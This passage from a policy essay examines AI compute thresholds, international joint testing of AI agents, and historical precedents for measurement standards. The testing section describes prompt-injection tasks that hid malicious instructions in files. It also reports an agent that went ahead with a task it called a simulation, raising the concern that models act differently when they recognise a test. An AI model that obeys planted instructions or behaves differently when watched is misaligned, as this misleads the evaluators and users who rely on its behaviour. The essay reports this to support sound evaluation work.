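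A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that have become ordinary, while developers become able to build models below it that are as capable as those it was meant to cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) that it isn't obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are cheaper computing, which brings smaller companies under the rules, and any evidence that models of a given size are harmless.

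For a ban, only the second problem matters much. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency kept improving at the central rate, after six years developers could stay within that limit and build a model that would now take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4 took. The ban would stay effective for longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because nobody could make the large runs in which the biggest efficiency gains appear. A 100-fold gain for small models over the eleven years they studied is only about 1.5-fold a year, or 12-fold over six years. Those models used far less than 10^24 FLOP, however, so they are only weak evidence of how fast efficiency would improve under the ban.

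None of this affects the unit or the counting rule. Counting rules go out of date when developers change how they train, but using more compute doesn't have that effect. For example, a rule on synthetic data applies as clearly to a run of 10^29 FLOP as to one of 10^25.

Governments could also set a relative threshold instead of a fixed one. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the most advanced models rather than to track a level of capability. A law might, for example, cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest. Such a rule would never need renegotiating, but a common way of counting compute would matter more, because the rule compares developers' figures with one another. Developers would also be less certain whether the law covered a model, since they would have to guess how much compute their competitors were about to use, and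 certainty is part of what makes compute attractive as a measure.

Growth in training compute may slow before any of this matters. Epoch AI found that the length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit developers would reach around 2027. Chip supply also limits growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. The top labs' compute has grown faster, but Epoch AI expects that it could be tied more closely to chip production within a few years, once those labs hold a much larger share of the world's supply. The table shows how much the largest runs would grow over six years in each case. The slowest case is the pace before 2010, when compute doubled about every two years.

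| Assumption about the largest runs | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 5-fold | 16,000-fold |
| Doubling every six months | 4-fold | 4,000-fold |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 2,000-fold |
| Growth matches chip sales | 2.5-fold | 240-fold |
| Pace before 2010 | 1.4-fold | 8-fold |

Only the last of these would keep a threshold from becoming much less relevant while governments negotiated. Slower growth would probably also slow efficiency gains, if many of them depend on scale. But it would give developers more reason to improve their models by other means, above all by having them compute for longer when people use them.

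### Computation during use

Generating a token with a finished model, which is called inference, takes a third as many operations as training on one. Total inference compute therefore overtakes training compute once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens, which a service with 100 million users each generating 5,000 tokens a day would reach in about three months.

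This matters to a regulator because more computation can produce a better answer to a single question, as well as serve more people. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words, before it replies. Software can put the same question to a model a hundred times and keep the most common answer, or let the model work for hours with a web browser and a place to store notes.

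*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) examined the European Union's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches any duty to computation during use. Ansari suggests, using illustrative rather than measured numbers, that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. A developer who could make that trade would go from California's threshold to a tenth of the European one.

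Adding the computation done during use to the total would not solve this. A finished model has one figure for training compute, but the computation during use depends on what each person asks of it. A popular chatbot that gave short answers would also have a larger total than a dangerous model that a few people ran for days. It would make more sense to limit how much computation a tester may use when examining a model, and that limit belongs in the rules for a test.

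### Hooker's objection and the first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a prominent case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, she considers them shortsighted because they assume that training compute and capability have a stable relationship, which the evidence doesn't support. In her view, more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and much of what a model can do depends on how people use it.

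In their response to her, Heim and Koessler concede that compute predicts risk only indirectly and imperfectly. Training compute predicts how well a model does at its training task, which predicts its capabilities, which in turn predict the risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would have a correlation of only about 0.5. Like Bommasani and colleagues, Heim and Koessler therefore want compute used only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model's capabilities. They don't want it to determine what a developer has to do to make a model safe. They point out that the EU takes a similar approach to online platforms, requiring any kind of platform with 45 million monthly users there to assess its risks.

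Compute is available early and is hard to manipulate. Unless it finds a better method, a developer can't cut its training compute without making the model worse, but it might be able to lower a test score without changing much else.

Since 2024, the evidence on how compute relates to capability has mostly supported Hooker. Heim and Koessler advised counting only the first stage of training, because later stages usually took about 1% as much compute and, in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, about 14%. A year later, Grok 4's second stage used as much compute as its first. Heim and Koessler also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but the 2025 report by Erben, Heim and colleagues found that the correlation between first-stage compute and capabilities had already weakened, partly because of reasoning models and synthetic data.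 Erben and colleagues added that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

But the more modest claim of Hooker's opponents, that more compute still improves models, has held up. Developers still increase their training compute about fivefold a year at great expense, which would be hard to explain if the increases had stopped making models better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still lists compute as one of three main drivers of progress, along with algorithms and data. Even Ansari, who rejects the idea that training compute determines capability at the frontier, keeps the thresholds as a way to decide which models to examine. The dispute is now mostly about how to examine the models that the thresholds select, and if several countries are to rely on the findings, they need tests whose results they all accept.

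### Tests that governments have run together

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have been working on such tests since November 2024, initially as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the group took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network also includes Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union, but not China.

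The Network ran its first joint test in November 2024 and its second in February 2025, according to *International joint testing exercise* by Britain's AI Security Institute. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third and largest tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report the results in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). All ten members except the United States took part in the third test, and they were more interested in how to test models than in ranking them.

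Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools to use. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that involved reading a file in which the testers had hidden a malicious instruction. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. With 156 tasks run once, a score near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

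People and two other models graded the results. Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The report contains two scores for the larger model in English, 57% from the Canadian team and 60% from the French one, possibly because the teams treated unclassifiable cases differently.

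The Canadian team also found that both models were more resistant to hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. When the team read the transcripts, they found that the models often failed to operate the Farsi tools at all, which is probably why they avoided harm. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Britain led the other part, on hacking. Two open-weight models attempted 119 exercises ten times each, and the testers changed one setting at a time. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a tool made a significant difference. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Making the choice of words more random made one model do worse but not the other, and the report's summary names the wrong model. The choice of exercises mattered most, since both models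 did far worse on the harder set.

### Why scores still vary

That result is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that prompts, tools and effort don't matter. The testers tried only two alternative prompts and two alternative sets of tools. When they removed the tool for running Python, the models could still run it through another tool. Both models had also stopped making progress before a million tokens, so a larger allowance didn't help.

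More capable models can make use of a larger budget. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's first agreed guidance, notes that more reasoning effort generally improves performance, at a higher cost. It cites later British work in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks. The guidance also warns that companies offering the same model may run it with lower-precision numbers or let it read less text at once. Two institutes that believe they are testing the same model could therefore in effect be testing different ones.

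How testers combine the results of repeated attempts can matter even more. In the easier set of hacking exercises, each model had mixed results on about half of the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Suppose a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts. It scores 30% if the testers take the average and 97% if they require only one success in ten attempts. The average is more useful to someone who wants to rely on the model, but a regulator worried about an attacker who can keep trying would prefer the second figure.

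Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, a problem metrologists never faced when measuring metal bars. In the third joint exercise, an agent told to invent a person and apply for a Social Security number went ahead, but described the task as a simulation with a fictional character. The transcript does not show whether it would have refused a request it thought was real. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report such remarks, but adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it and that researchers are still working out how to measure this.

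The guidance came out in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It tells evaluators to state in advance what they want to measure, to keep the questions they use for adjusting prompts separate from those they report results on, and to check automated graders against human graders. It doesn't cover agents, tests of a model's safeguards or how to interpret results. It also lets evaluators adapt the prompt to each model when they want to see its best performance, so two institutes could follow the guidance and publish different scores for the same model. NIST, whose draft the Network built on, says consistent practices for evaluating AI are "only beginning to emerge". AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will probably concentrate on agents.

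Unlike the metre, an agreed test also needs secrecy. Developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without any real improvement. Some questions about weapons or hacking are also dangerous to publish. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods while withholding such material, but a country outside the group would then have to trust questions it couldn't see.

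### What happened with temperature

Temperature is a closer precedent than length for measuring capability, because people could always compare lengths by laying two rods side by side. Daniel Fahrenheit and Anders Celsius published their temperature scales in the first half of the eighteenth century. Both used fixed points, which are temperatures that anyone could reproduce, such as that of melting ice. But fixed points didn't make thermometers agree at the temperatures in between. Suppose someone marks a mercury thermometer and a sealed alcohol one at 0 in melting ice and at 100 in steam, and divides both into equal degrees. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol will read about 43, because the two liquids expand differently.

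In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another (Hasok Chang, *Inventing Temperature*, 2004). Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass agreed poorly, while air thermometers agreed well. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to propose a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance.

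Gas thermometers were too awkward for everyday work, so in 1927 the CGPM adopted a conventional scale. It gave agreed values to six fixed points, from the boiling point of oxygen to the melting point of gold, and specified the instruments and formulas to use between them. Metrologists knew that it only approximated the theoretical scale, and they have revised it several times. In 1954, 230 years after Fahrenheit published his scale, the CGPM made the degree Kelvin a base unit and defined it from a single fixed point, the temperature at which ice, water and vapour can exist together.

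| Step | Temperature | AI capability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments that can rank | Seventeenth century | Many tests |
| Reproducible fixed points | Eighteenth century | None agreed |
| Comparisons between instruments | 1840s | Joint tests since 2024 |
| Theory of the quantity | 1848 | None |
| Conventional scale | 1927 | Unofficial indexes |
| Base unit | 1954 | None |

AI evaluation has therefore taken some of these steps out of order. The unofficial indexes already look a little like the scale of 1927. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to put models and many tests on a single numerical scale. Epoch AI publishes such an index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method to estimate its uncertainty better.

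The indexes have no theory behind them to show that there is one quantity to measure. Good thermometers will all rank two objects the same way by temperature, but good tests of AI can rank the same two models differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index in September 2026, 166, and led on mathematics but not on software engineering. Which model is "more capable" therefore depends on how much weight someone gives to each subject. Governments could agree on the weights, but they would have to agree on what they care about as well as how to measure it. Separate scales for hacking or biology would avoid some of that argument and be more useful to a regulator.

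The lack of fixed points is probably the easiest gap to fill. An open-weight model doesn't change after release, so institutes could pick several as references and run them through every new test. If an institute's score for a reference model was off, it would know that something was wrong with its set-up. NAAIMES already recommends a rough version of this, comparing early results with published scores to catch a badly configured model. Institutes would have to add new reference models every year or so, because today's would soon be little use for checking tests of the strongest models.

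## How long other measurement standards took

The metre is only one case, and it may have taken an unusually long or short time. Five other standards each share a feature with training compute. A new industry needed electrical units before anyone had agreed on them. Rival countries disagreed about where to put the prime meridian, a question with no right answer. A few computer makers settled how their machines would do floating-point arithmetic. Governments adopted global warming potential, a rough proxy, within a few years and kept it despite criticism. Nuclear material accounting has to be credible to countries that distrust one another.

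### Electrical units

When the Paris congress met in 1881, engineers and physicists were using at least 15 units of resistance, 12 of electromotive force (now measured in volts) and 10 of current. The congress endorsed the ohm and the volt as multiples of the physicists' units, which were defined in centimetres, grams and seconds, but nobody at a power station could calibrate a meter from such a definition. Silsbee (1949), in *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units*, explains that measuring directly from these definitions was slow and difficult, and that no country yet had a national laboratory to do it for everyone else. The congress therefore also wanted a standard that an isolated laboratory could reproduce. The ohm would be the resistance of a column of mercury one square millimetre in cross-section, at the temperature of melting ice.

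An international commission had to choose the length of the column that would define the ohm. By 1884 most of the best measurements were close to 106.3 centimetres, but the experts settled on 106 because they were sure of those three digits. They called the result the "legal ohm", but no government ever made it law because the last digit was in doubt, according to NIST's *Electric Units and Standards*. In 1893 delegates from ten governments met in Chicago and recommended 106.3, and the United States made the new units law the next year.

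However, the Chicago delegates mistakenly gave separate recipes for the ohm, the ampere and the volt, although any two of these units determine the third, because one volt drives one ampere through one ohm. Their recipe for the volt used a type of battery that they took to supply 1.434 volts. Later measurements gave a figure nearer 1.433, so a laboratory could get two values for the same voltage, 0.07% apart, depending on whether it used the battery or the recipes for the ohm and the ampere. Only six governments passed laws defining the units, and NIST found that, strictly speaking, no two of the definitions were the same.

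In 1908 a conference of 21 countries in London corrected the mistake by deriving the volt from the ohm and the ampere. The corrected definition didn't make the laboratories' results agree, though. Until 1906 the volt that British laboratories used had been about 0.1% smaller than the German one. In April and May 1910, scientists from the American, British, French and German laboratories compared their standards in Washington. The ampere was defined by how much silver a current deposited in a second. The scientists found that wrapping one electrode in filter paper, as the Chicago procedure required, made the deposit about 0.015% heavier. They put off completing the procedure, and no international body ever officially adopted a full version. But they agreed on values for the coils and batteries they had brought, and from 1 January 1911 their laboratories all used the same units.

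That is encouraging for compute, because auditors who compare their totals for one training run might also agree before any committee finalizes the full text of a counting rule.

Lord Rayleigh, who chaired the London conference, already suspected that the mercury column was "a fifth wheel to the coach". Once national laboratories offered calibrations, sending a battery from San Francisco to Washington was far cheaper than setting up a column of mercury. In 1928 American engineers asked for units derived directly from mechanical ones. German scientists wanted to change the definitions but keep the units the same size, much as the General Conference (CGPM) later did with the metre. The international committee preferred to change the sizes, which altered the ohm by 0.049%. By 1933 everyone wanted to change, according to BIPM's *ampere*, but some laboratories hadn't finished measuring the ratios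 between the old and new units. After a wartime delay, CIPM (1946) defined the new units, which came into use in 1948. Replacing the units took 20 years, compared with the 12 years governments had needed to get from the Paris congress to the Chicago recommendations.

### The prime meridian

Longitude can be counted from any line running from pole to pole. In the 1870s French charts used Paris, British charts used Greenwich, and others used Cadiz or Ferro, in the Canary Islands. A geographical congress in Antwerp proposed Greenwich for ocean charts in 1871. Geodesists meeting in Rome endorsed it for general use in 1883 and hoped that Britain would join the Metre Convention in return. Britain joined in September 1884, a month before governments met in Washington to choose the prime meridian, though probably more because it needed calibrations than because of the endorsement.

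France argued for a neutral line that crossed neither Europe nor America, and lost by 21 votes to 3. The conference then chose Greenwich by 22 votes to 1, with France and Brazil abstaining. Much of the world already used Greenwich, though it had no scientific advantage. Frederick Evans, a former head of the British Admiralty's chart office, told the delegates that the Admiralty had sold 157,325 charts in 1883 and that about a fifth of its sales in recent years had gone to foreign governments and their agents. French buyers had taken more than 35,000 charts since 1877. American railways had set their clocks by Greenwich the previous November and told the conference that they didn't want to change again.

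The diplomats overruled the geodesists on two technical points. The Rome meeting had recommended counting longitude in one direction, from 0 to 360 degrees, and starting the universal day at noon in Greenwich. The Washington conference chose 180 degrees each way and a day that starts at midnight, so the universal date would not change in the middle of the European working day. Astronomers kept starting their day at noon until 1925.

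These decisions were not binding, because the delegates could only refer them to their governments. Britain had made Greenwich time its legal time in 1880, and most European countries set their clocks by Greenwich within about ten years of the conference. France adopted Paris time nationwide in 1891. According to Europa Star's *The Mysteries of Time*, Gabriel Deville, a member of parliament, proposed a switch to Greenwich in 1896 but failed because his bill didn't mention Paris. The next year a colleague, Louis Boudenoot, proposed defining French legal time as Paris time minus 9 minutes and 21 seconds, which equals Greenwich time but doesn't mention Greenwich. His version passed without debate but became law only in 1911, and France kept the wording until 1978.

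Rivalry therefore delayed France by 27 years but didn't stop other countries from going ahead. French politicians accepted a British standard once they could describe it as French. American and Chinese regulators might similarly each publish the same counting rule in their own national document, which would be nearly as useful as publishing a joint one.

### IEEE 754

Until the 1980s, the same program could give different results on different makers' computers. Some machines could treat a number as nonzero when a program tested it, then as zero when the program divided by it. *The IEEE Standard 754* (Hough, 2019) describes the many mainframes and minicomputers of the 1960s and 1970s that led up to the standard. In 1977, a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) began writing common rules for floating-point arithmetic.

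The chip maker Intel was then designing an arithmetic chip, the 8087, with the help of William Kahan, a mathematician at Berkeley. Kahan wanted to offer the chip's arithmetic to the committee. In *IEEE 754*, an interview with Severance (1998), he recalled that Intel let him disclose the number formats, the special values and some of the reasoning behind them, but not the chip's architecture or how it calculated functions such as sines. Competitors could therefore adopt the same arithmetic without learning how Intel had built it, and a rule for counting compute would likewise reveal no secrets.

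A computer-science textbook chapter, *Historical Perspective and Further Reading*, calls the standards effort "surprisingly controversial". The main dispute was about very small numbers. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest number a computer can store at full precision is about 1.18 × 10^−38. If a program subtracted 1.2 × 10^−38 from 1.5 × 10^−38, the answer, 0.3 × 10^−38, was below that limit, and many computers rounded it to zero. A program that checked that the two numbers differed and then divided by their difference would fail. Kahan's draft kept such results at reduced precision, a method called gradual underflow.

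Digital Equipment Corporation, which made minicomputers with a different format, argued that gradual underflow would be slow and of little use. It commissioned a study from an outside expert, who endorsed the method in 1981. Intel had already begun selling the 8087 in 1980, and other manufacturers began to build products from the drafts. The IEEE published the standard in 1985, eight years after the committee started, and the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it in 1989. Governments played almost no part, and no general law required manufacturers to follow the standard.

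The standard was probably finished quickly because a few firms made most of the products and a working chip showed that the disputed method was practical. The firms' customers also wanted the same answer from every machine, and no company gained from arithmetic that gave a wrong result. Revising the standard has taken a long time for such modest changes. The 2008 revision took eight years, and Hough reports that the working group went through 50 drafts in three and a half years for the small 2019 update.

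The IEEE 754 standard defines floating-point arithmetic but not how to count operations when measuring training compute. Since 2008 it has defined a multiplication followed by an addition, rounded once at the end, as a single operation. A law that borrowed this definition could accidentally halve every total, because Epoch AI and the chip makers count the pair as two operations.

### Global warming potential

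Countries emit several greenhouse gases, and a treaty that sets one overall limit needs a way to add them up. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, proposed global warming potential, or GWP:

GWP = heat trapped by 1 kg of a gas over H years ÷ heat trapped by 1 kg of carbon dioxide over H years

The result depends heavily on H, because methane traps a lot of heat but mostly disappears within a few decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. On recent figures, methane's GWP is 81.2 over 20 years, 27.9 over 100 years and 7.95 over 500 years. The IPCC offered these three periods in 1990 only as candidates for discussion. Choosing between them is mostly a judgement about how much the near future matters. The governments that negotiated the Kyoto Protocol chose 100 years in 1997.

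The Kyoto Protocol adopted global warming potential (GWP) seven years after it was proposed. Governments already had a scientific panel whose numbers they accepted, and the Kyoto conference gave them a deadline for choosing a measure. They also had no established method to replace. Denmark started taxing some industrial gases by their GWP in 2001, and by about then industrialised countries were using it in their yearly emissions inventories. The Protocol did not take effect until 2005.

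Climate scientists have criticised global warming potential (GWP) from the start. It adds up the heat a gas traps over a period rather than measuring the effect on temperature at the end, and it treats a steady leak of methane much like a growing stock of carbon dioxide. Scientists have proposed several alternatives, but governments have kept GWP, probably because so many targets and prices now depend on it.

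The Kyoto governments kept their value for methane fixed for years while the science changed. Until the end of 2012, they counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the IPCC's 1995 value, although the panel published higher values in 2001 and 2007. They used 25 for the next period. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane has a total of 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent at the first value and 125 million at the second. Anyone can recalculate the old total because the inventory lists each gas separately. A counting rule for compute could likewise stay fixed for several years at a time.

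GWP is an overly optimistic precedent for compute thresholds in one respect. A kilogram of methane traps about as much heat as it did in 1990, so the revisions to GWP mostly reflect better knowledge, whereas the relationship between compute and capability itself changes.

### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to count plutonium and uranium in countries that might want to hide some, whereas the other four standards mostly helped people who wanted their figures to agree. Governments approved its statute in October 1956, and it started work in 1957. At first it inspected only particular plants or supplies, usually because the country that had sold them insisted.

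The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all its nuclear material and set a timetable for negotiating the inspection agreements. Once governments had this treaty and its deadline, a committee wrote a model agreement in under a year. The IAEA's board approved it in 1971, 15 years after the agency's statute. Finland's agreement took effect in 1972, and Japan's and those of several large West European countries followed in 1977.

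Inspectors check the books with a simple sum:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,980 and ends with 300 has 20 kilograms unaccounted for. In the late 1970s the IAEA settled on 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for material lost in the process. Twenty kilograms is two and a half times that. But if the plant's measurements are uncertain by 1% of the plutonium that passes through it, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the gap could easily be measurement error.

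The inspectors would need much better measurements to rely on the sum alone, so they also use seals, cameras and unannounced visits. To have a 95% chance of noticing a loss of 8 kilograms, with a false alarm in 5% of years, they would need an uncertainty of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03% of the plant's throughput. Auditors of training compute have the same problem on a larger scale, since the European Commission's tolerance of 30% is a thousand times as wide.

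Good accounts of declared nuclear material don't reveal a secret plant. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large undeclared weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. Governments approved wider inspection powers in 1997, but these apply only in countries that agree to them. Hidden training runs would pose the same problem for a standard on AI training compute.

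The treaty doesn't require the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China to accept the IAEA's full inspections, and they offer only the sites they choose. People who cite the IAEA as a model for AI often overlook this. Washington and Moscow could agree on the system during the Cold War partly because it applied mainly to other countries. They didn't accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. The two countries with the most training compute to declare are also the ones whose agreement matters most, so mutual inspection would probably take longer than the 15 years it took to reach the model agreement. The system is also expensive to run. The IAEA had 2,556 staff in 2022, compared with about 70 at the International Bureau (BIPM).

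### The coinage that nobody adopted

The association founded at the Paris exhibition of 1855 had asked for common currencies as well as common measures. Delegates from about twenty countries met in Paris in June and July 1867, during the exhibition that revived the campaign for the metre, to plan an international gold coinage. The French statesman Félix Esquirou de Parieu had already helped create a monetary union of France, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland, and wanted to extend it to the rest of the world.

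His plan looked easy because the three coins had nearly equal gold contents. A new French 25-franc piece would contain 7.26 grams of pure gold, while the British sovereign had 7.32 grams and the American five-dollar coin 7.52. Britain would have had to cut the pound's gold content by 0.9%, and the United States the dollar's by 3.5%. The delegates largely agreed on the plan, but their governments didn't carry it out. A British royal commission advised against it in 1868, a bill in the American Senate didn't pass, and after the Franco-Prussian War Germany gave its new mark a different gold content.

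The metre survived the same war, which suggests that the war wasn't the main reason the coinage plan failed. A country that adopted the metre could convert every old length exactly, without changing how much land anyone owned. Taking 3.5% of the gold out of the dollar would have cost a lender $35 in gold on every $1,000 owed, unless the law adjusted old debts. A new rule for counting training compute is more like the coinage change, because it can move a company across a legal threshold.

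### Comparing the intervals

The table dates each standard from its first formal proposal or, for nuclear accounting, from the IAEA's statute. "Common use" is the rough date by which most of the people concerned were using the standard.

| Standard | First proposal | Experts agreed | Governments adopted jointly | Early national law | Common use | Proposal to joint adoption | Proposal to common use |
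|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical units | 1861 | 1881 | 1893 | 1894 | 1911 | 32 years | 50 years |
| Prime meridian | 1871 | 1883 | 1884 | 1880 | about 1894 | 13 years | about 23 years |
| IEEE 754 | 1977 | 1985 | 1989 (standards bodies) | none | about 1990 | 12 years | about 13 years |
| Global warming potential | 1990 | 1990 | 1997 | 2001 | about 2000 | 7 years | about 10 years |
| Nuclear accounting | 1956 | 1971 | 1971 | 1972 | 1977 | 15 years | 21 years |
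| Common coinage | 1855 | 1867 | never | never | never | – | – |

The five successful cases took a median of 13 years from proposal to joint adoption. Including the metre, which took 24 years from the first exhibition to the treaty, raises the median to 14. Some of these figures depend heavily on the starting date. For example, electrical units took 32 years from the British Association's first committee but only 12 from the Paris congress.

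Standards spread fastest when governments or companies had little to give up. Most sailors' charts already used the Greenwich meridian, and no country had to abandon an older way of adding up greenhouse gases. Having few parties involved seems to have helped IEEE 754, and a conference with a fixed date helped both GWP and nuclear accounting. Standards took longest when they required difficult experiments, as in electricity, or checks on a party that might cheat. The prospect of losing money or legal advantage may be a greater obstacle than either, since it probably stopped the common coinage altogether.

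Governments took 23 years, until 2022, to decide to stop adding leap seconds. That is a good reason to doubt that standards now spread faster, even though the two shortest intervals are also the two most recent.

Six cases are too few to separate all these causes. GWP had an existing scientific panel, a deadline and no established rival, and any one of them might explain its seven years. The six successes also aren't a random sample, because each was chosen for a feature it shares with compute. Even if they were, and compute were one more draw from the same population, the chance that its interval would fall between the shortest and longest of the six, 7 and 32 years, would be only five in seven, or 71%.

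These cases are also included because people remember them. The Washington conference of 1884 voted by 21 to 0, with three abstentions, for new studies on decimal time and decimal angles. The vote was more united than the one for Greenwich, but the day is still divided into 24 hours, and hardly anyone looking for precedents mentions the resolution. Counting the coinage as an interval that never ends raises the median for the seven cases to 15 years. If half of all serious proposals failed, which is quite possible, a typical proposal would have no finite interval. The table is therefore a better guide to how long success took than to how likely it was.

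Comparisons within a single campaign are more informative than the average, because they hold the period and many of the people constant. The metre and the common coinage came out of the same exhibitions, but the coinage, which would have changed what people owed, failed. In nuclear accounting, governments agreed on how to count declared material 26 years before they agreed on stronger powers to look for undeclared material. Both comparisons suggest that governments could accept a rule for counting compute long before they agree to use it to decide who may train a model, or to let rivals check the count.
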